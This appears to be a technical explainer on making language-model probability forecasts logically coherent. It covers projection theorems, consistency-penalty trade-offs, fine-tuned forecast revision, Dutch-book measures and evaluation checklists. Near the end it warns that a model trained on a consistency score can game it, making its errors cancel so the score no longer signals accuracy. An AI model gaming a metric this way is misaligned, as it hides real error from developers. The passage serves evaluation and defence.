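Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.80 and "not A" 0.50. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.65 and 0.35, which takes 0.15 from each. Replacing a set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set is called projection. The table shows the squared errors before and after projection.

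| | Error on A | Error on "not A" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true, original answers | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| A is true, after projection | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 0.245 |
| A is false, original answers | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| A is false, after projection | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | 0.845 |

Projection lowers the total error by 0.045 whether A is true or false. But if A is true, the error on A alone roughly triples, from 0.04 to 0.1225.

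Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version of this result, building on work by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. For squared error, let q be the model's list of probabilities, π the nearest coherent list, and w the actual truth values, written as ones and zeros. Then

$$\|w-\pi\|^2 \le \|w-q\|^2 - \|\pi-q\|^2$$

where the double bars with a square mean the sum of the squared differences. The total squared error falls by at least the squared distance that the probabilities moved. In the example, that is 2 × 0.15², or 0.045.

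The proof uses two facts about coherent lists. The truth values of any possible world form a coherent list, because a probability distribution can put all its weight on one world. A weighted average of two coherent lists is also coherent, because averaging two probability distributions gives another one. Moving from π a fraction ε of the way towards w therefore gives another coherent list. Its squared distance from q is

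$$\|\pi-q\|^2 + 2\varepsilon\,(w-\pi)\cdot(\pi-q) + \varepsilon^2\|w-\pi\|^2$$

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Since π is the nearest coherent list to q, this distance can't be smaller than the first term. For a tiny ε the last term is negligible, so the middle term can't be negative. The original error can be expanded in the same way:

$$\|w-q\|^2 = \|w-\pi\|^2 + \|\pi-q\|^2 + 2\,(w-\pi)\cdot(\pi-q)$$

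The last term is zero or more, which proves the inequality.

For the albatross, projection changes the probabilities of 0.95 for "bird" and 0.40 for "animal" to 0.675 for both. The total squared error falls by 0.15 if both statements are true or both are false, and by 0.70 if the albatross is an animal but not a bird.

Finding the nearest fully coherent list can take far too long when there are many statements. But the proof works for any set of lists that contains the actual truth values and all averages of its own members, so it also works for the set of lists that satisfy a single constraint. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a method that corrects a few related forecasts at a time. The total squared error is lower than at the start however early the method stops, even if the forecasts are not yet coherent.

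The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers every continuous proper scoring rule, not only squared error. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they really believe. Under any such rule, an incoherent forecast always has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible world, and a coherent forecast has no alternative that does.

### What the guarantee leaves open

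*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that the nearest coherent probabilities depend on how we measure distance, and that the guarantee holds only for the measure that matches the scoring rule. For cross-entropy, the matching projection changes 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.667 and 0.333.

A mismatch between the projection and the score can do serious harm. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The projection for squared error changes these to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the third outcome occurs, the total squared error falls from 1.53 to 1.50, but the cross-entropy becomes infinite because the projection gave a true statement a probability of zero. Absolute error isn't a proper score, and the guarantee fails more mildly there. For probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, projection leaves the total absolute error unchanged.

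In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) uses the same three probabilities to show that projection can worsen calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average absolute gap rises from 0.167 to 0.20 after projection, although the average squared gap falls.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single question. Kato proves that without labels, no method of changing a model's answer to an uncertain question is guaranteed not to make that answer worse, because the original answer may have been the best one. If 80 percent of statements like A are true, changing 0.80 to 0.65 raises the expected squared error on A by 0.15², or 0.0225. The overall improvement then comes entirely from the other question.

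Yes-or-no accuracy can fall too. Suppose A is true and the model gives it a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.70. Only the first is on the correct side of 0.5. After projection they are 0.45 and 0.55, both on the wrong side, although the total squared error has fallen from 0.65 to 0.605.

The main limitation for training is that a penalty may not lead to the nearest coherent answers. In the rabbit example, the model gives the premise 1.00 and the conclusion 0.50, and the correct answers are 1.00 and 0.85. Moving to the nearest pair that satisfies the rule, 0.83 and 0.70, reduces the squared distance from the correct answers from 0.12 to 0.05. Lowering only the premise, to 0.59, satisfies the rule equally well but raises the squared distance to 0.29.

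This example compares the answers with correct probabilities instead of outcomes because a rule with exceptions can fail in the actual world, where the rabbit may visit the lion but not the mouse. Even this weaker guarantee does not hold for a product rule with two or more uncertain premises, because averaging two lists that satisfy the rule can give a list that breaks it.

Dragonevskiy extended the projection theorem to partial sets of constraints and concluded that a penalty on betting profits shouldn't conflict with accuracy at the optimum. But training without an anchor then lowered accuracy on facts by seven points. This result is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best available point rather than the point that training reaches.

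### Where a real trade-off comes from

The opening argument depends on four assumptions: the constraints are valid, the penalty is zero for correct probabilities, the model can give the best answer to every question, and the task loss scores all of those answers. Each source of a trade-off between consistency and accuracy violates one of these assumptions.

| Source | When it costs accuracy |
|---|---|
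| Invalid or oversimplified constraints | The correct probabilities have a penalty above zero |
| Empty solutions, such as all zeros | Known answers are too few, or the penalty too strong, to prevent them |
| Limited capacity and shared parameters | The most accurate model that training can reach still breaks the constraints |
| Scoring only some questions | The test leaves out the answers that improved |
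| Texts that disagree | The task loss rewards imitating each writer |

The product constraint for a conclusion with two sources is one oversimplified constraint, and the semantic loss has a similar effect by penalizing honest uncertainty. Projection can also reduce accuracy when the rule is wrong. If an albatross could be a bird without being an animal, projecting its two probabilities would raise the total error in that case from 0.16 to 0.56. It is easy to leave a possibility out of the rules. Kato simulated a perfectly calibrated model that answered questions about two of three possible labels. When the rules omitted the third label, the method for detecting miscalibration reported an error of at least 0.20, though the real error was zero.

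The effect of limited capacity is harder to see because it can occur with a perfectly valid rule. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, compare the most accurate model of a given type with the model that minimizes error plus λ times the violation. Error is the average probability given to wrong answers, and violation is the average probability given to answers the constraint forbids. They prove that

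$$\text{extra error} \le \lambda \times (V_{\text{accurate}} - V_{\min})$$

where the first V is the violation of the most accurate model and the second is the lowest violation that any model of that type can reach. If these are 0.10 and 0, a λ of 0.5 can raise the error by up to 0.05. Wang and colleagues show that the full cost can occur even if the correct answer never breaks the constraint. If the most accurate model also has the lowest violation, the cost is zero. Large networks are more likely to come close to this.

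A consistency penalty can make a model less accurate if, for example, the model ignores the word "not". Such a model has to give a true statement and its negation the same probability p. If nine in ten questions use the plain statement and the rest use the negation, the average squared error is lowest at p = 0.90, where it is 0.09. Adding the direct penalty, |p + p′ − 1|, where p′ is the probability given to the negation, with a weight λ of 0.4 or more lowers p to 0.50 and raises the error to 0.25. A model that could read "not" would answer 1 and 0, so the penalty would be zero and would not raise its error.

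In this theory, the penalty also tends to shrink the gap between training and test results, because it rules out models that break the constraints and so leaves fewer that can fit a small training set by luck. Whether this benefit outweighs the extra error depends on the amount of labelled data. This is consistent with the experiment on handwritten digits, where the penalty helped a great deal with 100 labels but not at all when every picture was labelled.

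Scoring only some of the questions can make a correction that reduces total error appear to increase it. Kato describes a model that always answers correctly and with certainty about A, but always gives "not A" a probability of one half. Both sets of answers are calibrated if A is true half the time, but together they are never coherent. When A is true, projection changes the probabilities of A and "not A" from 1.00 and 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.25. The total squared error halves, from 0.25 to 0.125, but the error on A rises from zero to 0.0625, so a test that asked only about A would show only the increase.

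If some questions matter more than others, the distance should give their errors more weight. Suppose the squared error on A counts nine times as much as the squared error on "not A". The nearest coherent pair to 0.80 and 0.50 is then 0.77 and 0.23, and moving to it is certain to reduce the weighted total error. If A were true, ordinary projection would have roughly doubled that total, from 0.61 to 1.225.

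The last source in the table concerns the loss used to train models to predict text. Dragonevskiy considers texts by two equally large groups of writers who disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. If 70 percent of the texts that affirm the claim are in one style and 70 percent of those that deny it are in the other, the best text predictor affirms the claim with probability 0.70 after text in the first style and 0.30 after text in the second. More data can't remove this difference, because style helps predict the next word. Training the model to give the same answer in both styles therefore makes its text prediction slightly worse. It doesn't have to make the model's factual answers less accurate, because the style of a user's question is not evidence about the claim.

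### Reconciling forecasts by their reasoning

Projection does not use information about which of two conflicting answers is better, so it changes both. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent, which can't both be right. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both answers improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, projection makes the first answer, which was exactly right, worse, but the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

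Yuan and colleagues developed a method that uses the reasons behind each forecast to decide which forecast to change. GPT-5.1, with access to a news search, first estimated the probabilities of real events and wrote a short justification for each estimate. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that draws on prediction markets and on public datasets about subjects such as the economy. The search excluded prediction markets and anything published after a question's release.

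For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three kinds of related questions: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. A language model checked the logic and rejected about 9 percent of the sets of alternatives and very few of the others. Yuan and colleagues then reviewed 150 approved groups themselves and found no mistakes. The test groups had about seven questions on average, and GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately.

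They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, to revise the forecasts. Its prompt contains every question in a group with GPT-5.1's probability and reasoning. The program reads each revised forecast from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The loss is

$$0.33 \times \text{Brier score} + 0.33 \times \text{violation} + 0.34 \times \text{change}$$

The Brier score covers only the original questions, whose outcomes are known, while the other two terms also cover the related questions. For opposites and sets of alternatives, the violation is the squared difference between the sum of the probabilities and 1. For chains, it is the average amount by which an event's probability exceeds that of the next, broader event, multiplied by five. The change, which Yuan and colleagues call the proximity term, is the mean squared difference from GPT-5.1's forecasts. It penalizes empty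 solutions such as giving one half to every event and its opposite, which would discard most of the original forecasts.

Each training batch contained whole groups, so the program could compute every violation. Training lasted two epochs, and Yuan and colleagues kept the copy with the lowest total loss on validation questions. They repeated this with three random seeds. The test had 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions, all released after Qwen3.6. Both kinds counted equally in the averages.

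| | GPT-5.1 | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9.3% |
| Violation, opposites | 0.047 | 0.005 | −89% |
| Violation, sets of alternatives | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90% |
| Violation, chains | 0.019 | 0.003 | −83% |

All four improvements are statistically significant, and the Brier score improved by similar amounts with each seed. The gain was larger on market questions (11.1 percent) than on dataset questions (7.7 percent).

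Yuan and colleagues also tested other methods, as well as versions of their own method with one part removed. In the table, negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and the middle column combines results for opposites and sets of alternatives.

| Method | Brier score | Sums to 1 | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
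| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 as the reviser, without fine-tuning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 given the rules but not the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Moving forecasts towards the group's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
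| Making every forecast more extreme | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |

The consistency loss made the forecasts much more consistent, but we see no sign that it made them more accurate. The Brier score was slightly better without it, though the difference was well within what chance could produce. This result shows that training can greatly improve consistency without measurably reducing accuracy.

The reasoning mattered most for accuracy. Without it, fine-tuning improved accuracy by 2.7 percent, about the same as projection, which requires no training. With only the numbers, the model evidently had little basis for deciding which forecast to trust. Seeing related questions mattered less than the method's design suggests. A model trained on ten separate forecasts of the same question was about as accurate as the full method. A simple average of ten forecasts wasn't significantly less accurate either,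 but both alternatives left far more violations of logical consistency.

Training on outcomes made the forecasts more consistent even without a consistency loss, probably because the model saw all the related forecasts together and learned to correct errors in them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a similar result from Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes and reduced inconsistencies that the training didn't target. Andrews regards penalties for incoherence as a complement to other training signals, not a replacement.

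The third-to-last row is a warning that removing every violation can leave forecasts less accurate. This happened when GPT-5.1 had to make its forecasts obey the rules without seeing the reasoning. Projection also removed every violation, but it changed the forecasts as little as possible.

Projection's modest gain of 2.8 percent partly reflects which questions the test scored. The theorem guarantees an improvement over the whole group, while the Brier score in the table covers only the original questions. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on those and 0.176 on their opposites. If p and p′ are the two forecasts, projecting the pair alone gives both questions the same squared error, which on average is

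$$\frac{0.152 + 0.176}{2} - \frac{0.047}{4} \approx 0.152$$

where 0.047 is the average squared violation, (p + p′ − 1)². The opposites would have improved by about 14 percent and the original questions not at all. The gain that projection did make on the original questions must therefore have come from the other constraints. The trained model improved both sides, to 0.138 and 0.141.

### Correcting answers or training the model

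Dragonevskiy tested projection on an untrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, instead of a forecasting system. The 206 test pairs were about real facts, and each was either a statement and its negation or two wordings of the same question. Projection raised yes-or-no accuracy from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on the negation pairs but lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on the paraphrases.

For either kind of pair, the nearest coherent answers lie halfway between the original ones, so the total squared error can't have risen. Yes-or-no accuracy could drop on paraphrases only because it is a different measure. For example, if a true statement gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.30 in another, projection changes both to 0.425, and the one answer that was correct becomes wrong. The drop was at most 13 answers, so it could also be due to chance.

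A plausible explanation for the gain on negations is that projection removes a model's tendency to say "yes". A model with this tendency may give a statement 0.90 and its negation 0.60. Both are above 0.5, so one answer must be wrong. Projection changes them to 0.65 and 0.35, which keeps the difference between them. If the statement is true, both answers are now correct. Averaging the answers to two paraphrases doesn't remove the tendency, because both answers share it.

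Wang and colleagues analysed a related correction that makes a classifier give less probability to answers the constraint forbids. They prove that it can reduce the error only if the model breaks the constraint more often than the true answers do. A training penalty reduces the violations that this correction relies on, so the benefits of the two methods don't simply add up. Combining them can still make sense, because the correction can undo some of the bias that the penalty introduces.

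The same combination would suit the forecasting method. Its revised forecasts still had 10 to 17 percent of the original violations, and projecting the forecasts would remove those without raising any group's total squared error. Yuan and colleagues don't report testing this.

The choice also depends on how people will use the model. Each time someone asks a question, projection needs the answers to all the related questions and the rules that connect them. The method of Yuan and colleagues needs these too. It makes about seven forecasts with a news search for each question, then uses a second model to revise them. That may be worthwhile for an important forecast but not for an ordinary chat. A model fine-tuned to answer consistently can answer each question separately without extra computation, though the training may not have moved its answers closer to the truth.

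## Checking a trained model

Training directly penalizes violations of consistency, so a low level of violation afterward shows only that the penalty was strong enough. To find out whether the answers improved, a developer has to use several consistency measures and also check the model's answers against known ones, because a model that gives every statement a probability of 0 gets a perfect score on some of the most common measures.

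### What the measures count

Researchers mostly use four kinds of score:

- the share of constraints whose violation is below a threshold, such as 0.01;
- the share of rules kept, among those whose premise the model accepts (gives more than 0.50);
- the average squared violation;
- the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever turns out to be true. Andrews and Sarkar score a model by the best Dutch book against it:

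$$\max_b \; \min_w \; \sum_i b_i\,(w_i - p_i)$$

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for statement i, and wᵢ is 1 if the statement is true in the possible world w and 0 if it isn't. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the statement, and the stakes' absolute values add up to at most 1. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize its lowest earnings across all possible worlds.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination gains 0.0111 whatever happens. This number also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent, because moving each of the three by 0.0111 would make them coherent and no smaller change would.

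The rules about Dave have exceptions, so a bettor needs conditional bets too. A ticket on "round if green" costs 0.80. It pays 1 if Dave is green and round, pays nothing if he is green but not round, and returns the 0.80 if he isn't green. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to "green" but only 0.36 to "round". The bettor buys one ticket on "round", sells one on "round if green" and sells 0.8 of a ticket on "green". This earns at least 0.36, or about 0.13 for each of the 2.8 tickets traded.

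The table scores three invented models. "Average error" is the mean distance from the correct probabilities.

| | Correct | Inconsistent | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big", "green", "round" | 1.00, 0.90, 0.72 | 1.00, 0.90, 0.36 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Constraints met within 0.01 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Rules kept | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 0 |
| Average squared violation | 0 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Guaranteed profit, using the rules | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
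| Guaranteed profit, using the rules and the fact that Dave is big | 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Average probability | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average error | 0 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

The all-zero model ties with the correct one on three of the four measures. It accepts no premises, so its share of rules kept is 0 divided by 0, and a program that treats this as 100 percent would give it a perfect score on that measure too. Any report of the share of rules kept should therefore include how many premises the model accepted. The share of rules kept suits rules without exceptions, because for a rule with "seldom", the correct answer of 0.15 would count as a broken rule.

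Betting can reveal the problem with the all-zero model only when the bettor may use a known fact. For example, the text states that Dave is big, so a ticket on "big" at a price of 0 is certain to pay 1. Without such facts, a profit of zero shows only that the answers are coherent. Andrews points out that if the profit is zero, no other test of the same answers could find them incoherent.

Two models can rank in opposite orders depending on whether a consistency check counts violations above a threshold or averages their size. *Beyond Calibration* compares Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers, the sum was off by more than 0.1 for 11.9 percent of pairs, compared with 19.0 percent for Jev. But Qwen's violations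 were much larger when they occurred, so its average violation was 0.122, compared with 0.064 for Jev.

An ordinary average also ignores where on the scale a contradiction lies. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60, the total misses 1 by 0.10. The total for 0.89 and 0.01 misses by the same amount, but there the model gives the negation a chance of 1 in 100 when its other answer implies 11 in 100. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a betting measure based on logarithms, which scores the first pair at about 0.010 and the second at 0.057. They count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or more.

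The guaranteed profit depends on which questions the test includes. Adding a question can raise the profit but never lower it, so models should be compared on the same set of questions. The profit also reflects the worst contradiction more than the number of contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar combined questions about two stocks, with no question linking the two, the profit was the larger of the two stocks' profits.

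### Faults in reading out the probabilities

A fault in the readout can look like incoherence or hide it. The standard safeguard is a coverage filter, which drops a question if the possible answer words together receive less than half of the model's probability for the next token. Dragonevskiy used this filter, and it missed three faults:

- One answer option was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted some of the answers while coverage stayed high, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the whole first run.
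- One model's template for written reasoning used up the position where the answer token should have been.
- In a format with numbered options, the answers had almost no relation to those in the other two formats, and an irrelevant opening sentence could reverse them.

The filter checks whether the model chose one of the permitted answers, but not whether the program interpreted the choice correctly. Dragonevskiy found all three faults by betting across formats, since a bettor can make a large profit when the model appears to give a statement a high probability in one format and a low probability in another. Asking a few questions with obvious answers would be another easy way to catch an inverted scale.

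The choice of readout affects the score even when the readouts have no faults. Qwen's average violation was 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities, but 0.293 when they were taken from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. With the second readout, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. A developer who used one readout before training and the other after it could therefore report a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

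Some systems answer the same question differently each time. *Beyond Calibration* estimates a noise floor, the violation a coherent system would show if its answers varied as much. Jev's violation was about five times its noise floor, so random variation explains only a small part of it.

### Steps in judging the training

A developer can check a trained model in the following order:

1. Before training, set aside test questions with known answers. Include subjects, rules and wordings that the training won't use, and keep the readout fixed from here on.
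2. Train several copies with different random seeds. For comparison, keep the original model and train others without the penalty, including some that receive every known answer the penalized model receives.
3. Measure accuracy and the Brier score, separately for premises and conclusions and for true and false statements.
4. Compare the average probability before and after training with the share of statements that are true.
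5. Measure how confident the answers are, on questions the model could know the answer to and on questions it couldn't.
6. Ask the questions again in negated and reworded forms.
7. Measure the violation on familiar and unfamiliar rules.
8. Test general language ability, for example by perplexity on ordinary text and a few unrelated tasks.
9. Report every seed as well as the average.

For step 5, Dragonevskiy uses a measure called informativeness:

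$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{H(0.5)} \qquad \text{where} \quad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Informativeness is 0 for a probability of one half, 0.53 for 0.90, and 1 for complete certainty in either direction. High informativeness isn't good in itself. A model that answers one half to everything scores 0, but the all-zero model scores 1, which is higher than the 0.56 average for the correct answers about Dave. Questions about invented people make informativeness easier to interpret, because a model has no basis for certainty about them.

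Each check misses some failures, so the developer needs all of them.

| Failure | Checks it can pass | Checks that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every statement | implications, product rules, rewording, informativeness | average probability, negated questions |
| One half for every statement | implications, negated questions, rewording | informativeness |
| 0 for plain statements, 1 for those with "not" | product rules, negated questions, informativeness | accuracy on true statements |
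| Ignoring the word "not" | facts, implications | negated questions |
| Learning only the training wording | every check in that wording | unfamiliar wordings |
| Losing fluency | every check on short answers | perplexity, unrelated tasks |

The third failure is the hardest to detect without labels. On a test that contains each statement and its negation equally often, the model's average probability would be correct, at one half, and the model would pass the negation check. Overall accuracy could also be high if most of the plain statements were false. Only accuracy on the true statements would clearly show the problem.

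Averages over seeds can hide a collapse. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the violation was close to zero in all four penalized runs, including the two that had failed.

### Measurements of models without this training

A developer also needs to know how consistent models are to begin with. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next day, each in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

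GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model tested, but its coherence depended on how the questions were asked. When it saw all 14 events in one prompt, nearly all the incoherence disappeared. It was less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, or when prompts included irrelevant remarks. The remark that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%" had one of the largest effects, and even a mention of morning coffee had a measurable one. Randomness wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, since 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. Tests of a trained model should therefore spread related questions across separate sessions and include distracting remarks, because a single prompt without distractions can make the model look much more consistent than it will be in use.

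Current models pass the simplest checks and fail harder ones. Potash tested whether models obey the law of total probability when part of the situation is hidden. One item concerns a textile plant that may close. A newspaper, which may be careful or careless, reports that it won't. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure has to be

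$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer for closure with the figure calculated from its other answers. The average gap, measured in log-odds, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near a probability of one half, 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. Yet in every model, the probabilities of the hidden possibilities typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, so a developer who tested only sums like these would have found almost nothing wrong.

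Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. If a gap changes at random with the wording, averaging three answers leaves a third of the noise variance. Subtracting that third from the average squared gap leaves the persistent part. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that asking several times and averaging would help GLM more and leave most of Gemini's inconsistency in place. When one wording led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more consistent.

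Potash designed the test with LawZero's work in mind. LawZero, a non-profit research organization in Montreal, wants to train a predictor whose objective penalizes inconsistencies of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. In a well-trained system, the two answers would agree.

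To prevent empty answers, Bengio and colleagues' plan also requires a training loss that is zero only for the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from updating a broad starting distribution on all the training data. An all-zero predictor would therefore have a positive loss. They support this requirement for a future design with arguments, not a trained model, and the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine essay from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

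Dragonevskiy's measurements show how easily a low violation can mislead. Before any training, the median guaranteed profit was 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, zero for the 3-billion version and 0.0001 for the 7-billion version. All three were below 0.05, the level Dragonevskiy had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Incoherence seemed to have nearly vanished in the larger models.

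The seven-billion-parameter model, however, was almost certain of nearly everything. Its informativeness was close to 1 for most groups of questions, and even at the 10th percentile it was at least 0.70, which corresponds to a probability below about 0.05 or above 0.95. A model that answers "yes" with certainty to everything satisfies the rules about paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity, which made up most of the test. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the larger models' apparent coherence is only confidence. SmolLM3-3B, from another developer, behaved more sensibly. Its informativeness was much higher on questions about real things than on those about invented ones.

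The median also did not show large contradictions on some statements and subjects. When Dragonevskiy compared the seven-billion-parameter model's answers in two formats, the profit was above 0.25 for 13 percent of the statements, which means the two probabilities differed by more than 0.50. On negations and paraphrases, the model's median profit was zero for capital cities, 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, where the maximum is 0.50. A report on a trained model should therefore break the violation down by subject and type of rule.

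### Whether a consistency score predicts accuracy

If consistency reliably predicted accuracy, developers could judge a model's forecasts before knowing the outcomes. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, using forecasters built from eight language models on 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. They applied ten consistency checks and compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

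| Check | Prediction platforms | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. A forecaster that always answers one half fails it, since 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.25, not 0.50. The same forecaster passes the negation and paraphrase checks, which may be one reason those checks predict accuracy less well. The correlation of 0.92 is impressive, but it is the highest of 40, since Paleka and colleagues used two measures of violation on each set of questions.

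Some of the relationship between consistency and accuracy exists because better models do better at most things. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined consistency score. Across the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar, the rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was higher, at 0.91, but the training data for several of those models may have included the stock returns they were supposed to predict.

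Comparing answers from the same model avoids confusing consistency with a model's overall ability. Within each model, Potash found that larger gaps went with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since any contradiction involves an error. A large gap is a good reason to distrust an answer, but it is a poor guide to correcting it because which answer is wrong varies from model to model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure calculated from the other answers was closer to the truth in 64 percent of the most inconsistent cases, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 it was closer in only 28 percent.

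Kato worked out what such contradictions can prove about calibration when the true answers are unknown. Suppose a model gives A and "not A" one of four pairs of probabilities, equally often: 0 and 0.50, 1 and 0.50, 0 and 0.75, or 1 and 0.25. The two probabilities add up to 1 on average, so the averages alone don't show a contradiction. But if the answers about A are calibrated, A is never true when the model gives it 0 and always true when the model gives it 1. "Not A" is then always true when it gets 0.75 and never true when it gets 0.25, so those answers are each off by 0.25. The calibration error averaged over all the answers is 1/16, and Kato shows that no other set of true answers would make it smaller.

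The average distance from coherence in this example is 3/16, but reporting that as the calibration error would be an overclaim, because the answers only prove an error of at least 1/16. The smaller bound is valid, but rounding the answers can make it jump to zero or back. Kato therefore developed a more stable version and applied it to four predictors on two sets of classification questions. One of the eight planned combinations dropped out after a pilot. For the other seven, the provable lower bounds on calibration error ranged from 0.029 to 0.194.

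These bounds can show that a model is miscalibrated, but not that it is well calibrated. A fully coherent model always has a bound of zero, however wrong its answers are, and Kato interprets zero as "not refuted". Consistency training can remove the evidence this method relies on. If training makes a model's wrong answers agree with each other, the bound falls to zero while the calibration error stays the same.

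A simple calculation shows why a useful predictor of accuracy can stop working in the same way. Suppose a model's answer to a statement is off by an error e₁ and its answer to the negation by e₂. The two probabilities then add up to 1 + e₁ + e₂, so the violation is

$$|e_1 + e_2|$$

Before a model is trained on the violation, the two errors, e₁ and e₂, may be largely independent, and the violation tends to be large when they are large. Training on the violation can make e₂ equal to −e₁. The violation is then zero whether the errors are 0.01 or 0.50, so it no longer indicates accuracy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimize for it.

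Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster without training a model. It asked GPT-4o mini a question and a related one, adjusted the two answers until they were consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. They warn that a model trained on the consistency score could exploit it, and suggest having an adversary generate new checks that the model is likely to fail.

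A developer can also keep some consistency checks out of training, and out of the choice of penalty weight and stopping point. Checks on conditional probabilities are good ones to hold back, because they predicted accuracy best and a model can't pass them by always answering one half. A model that always answers zero would still pass, so the final test also needs statements known to be true.
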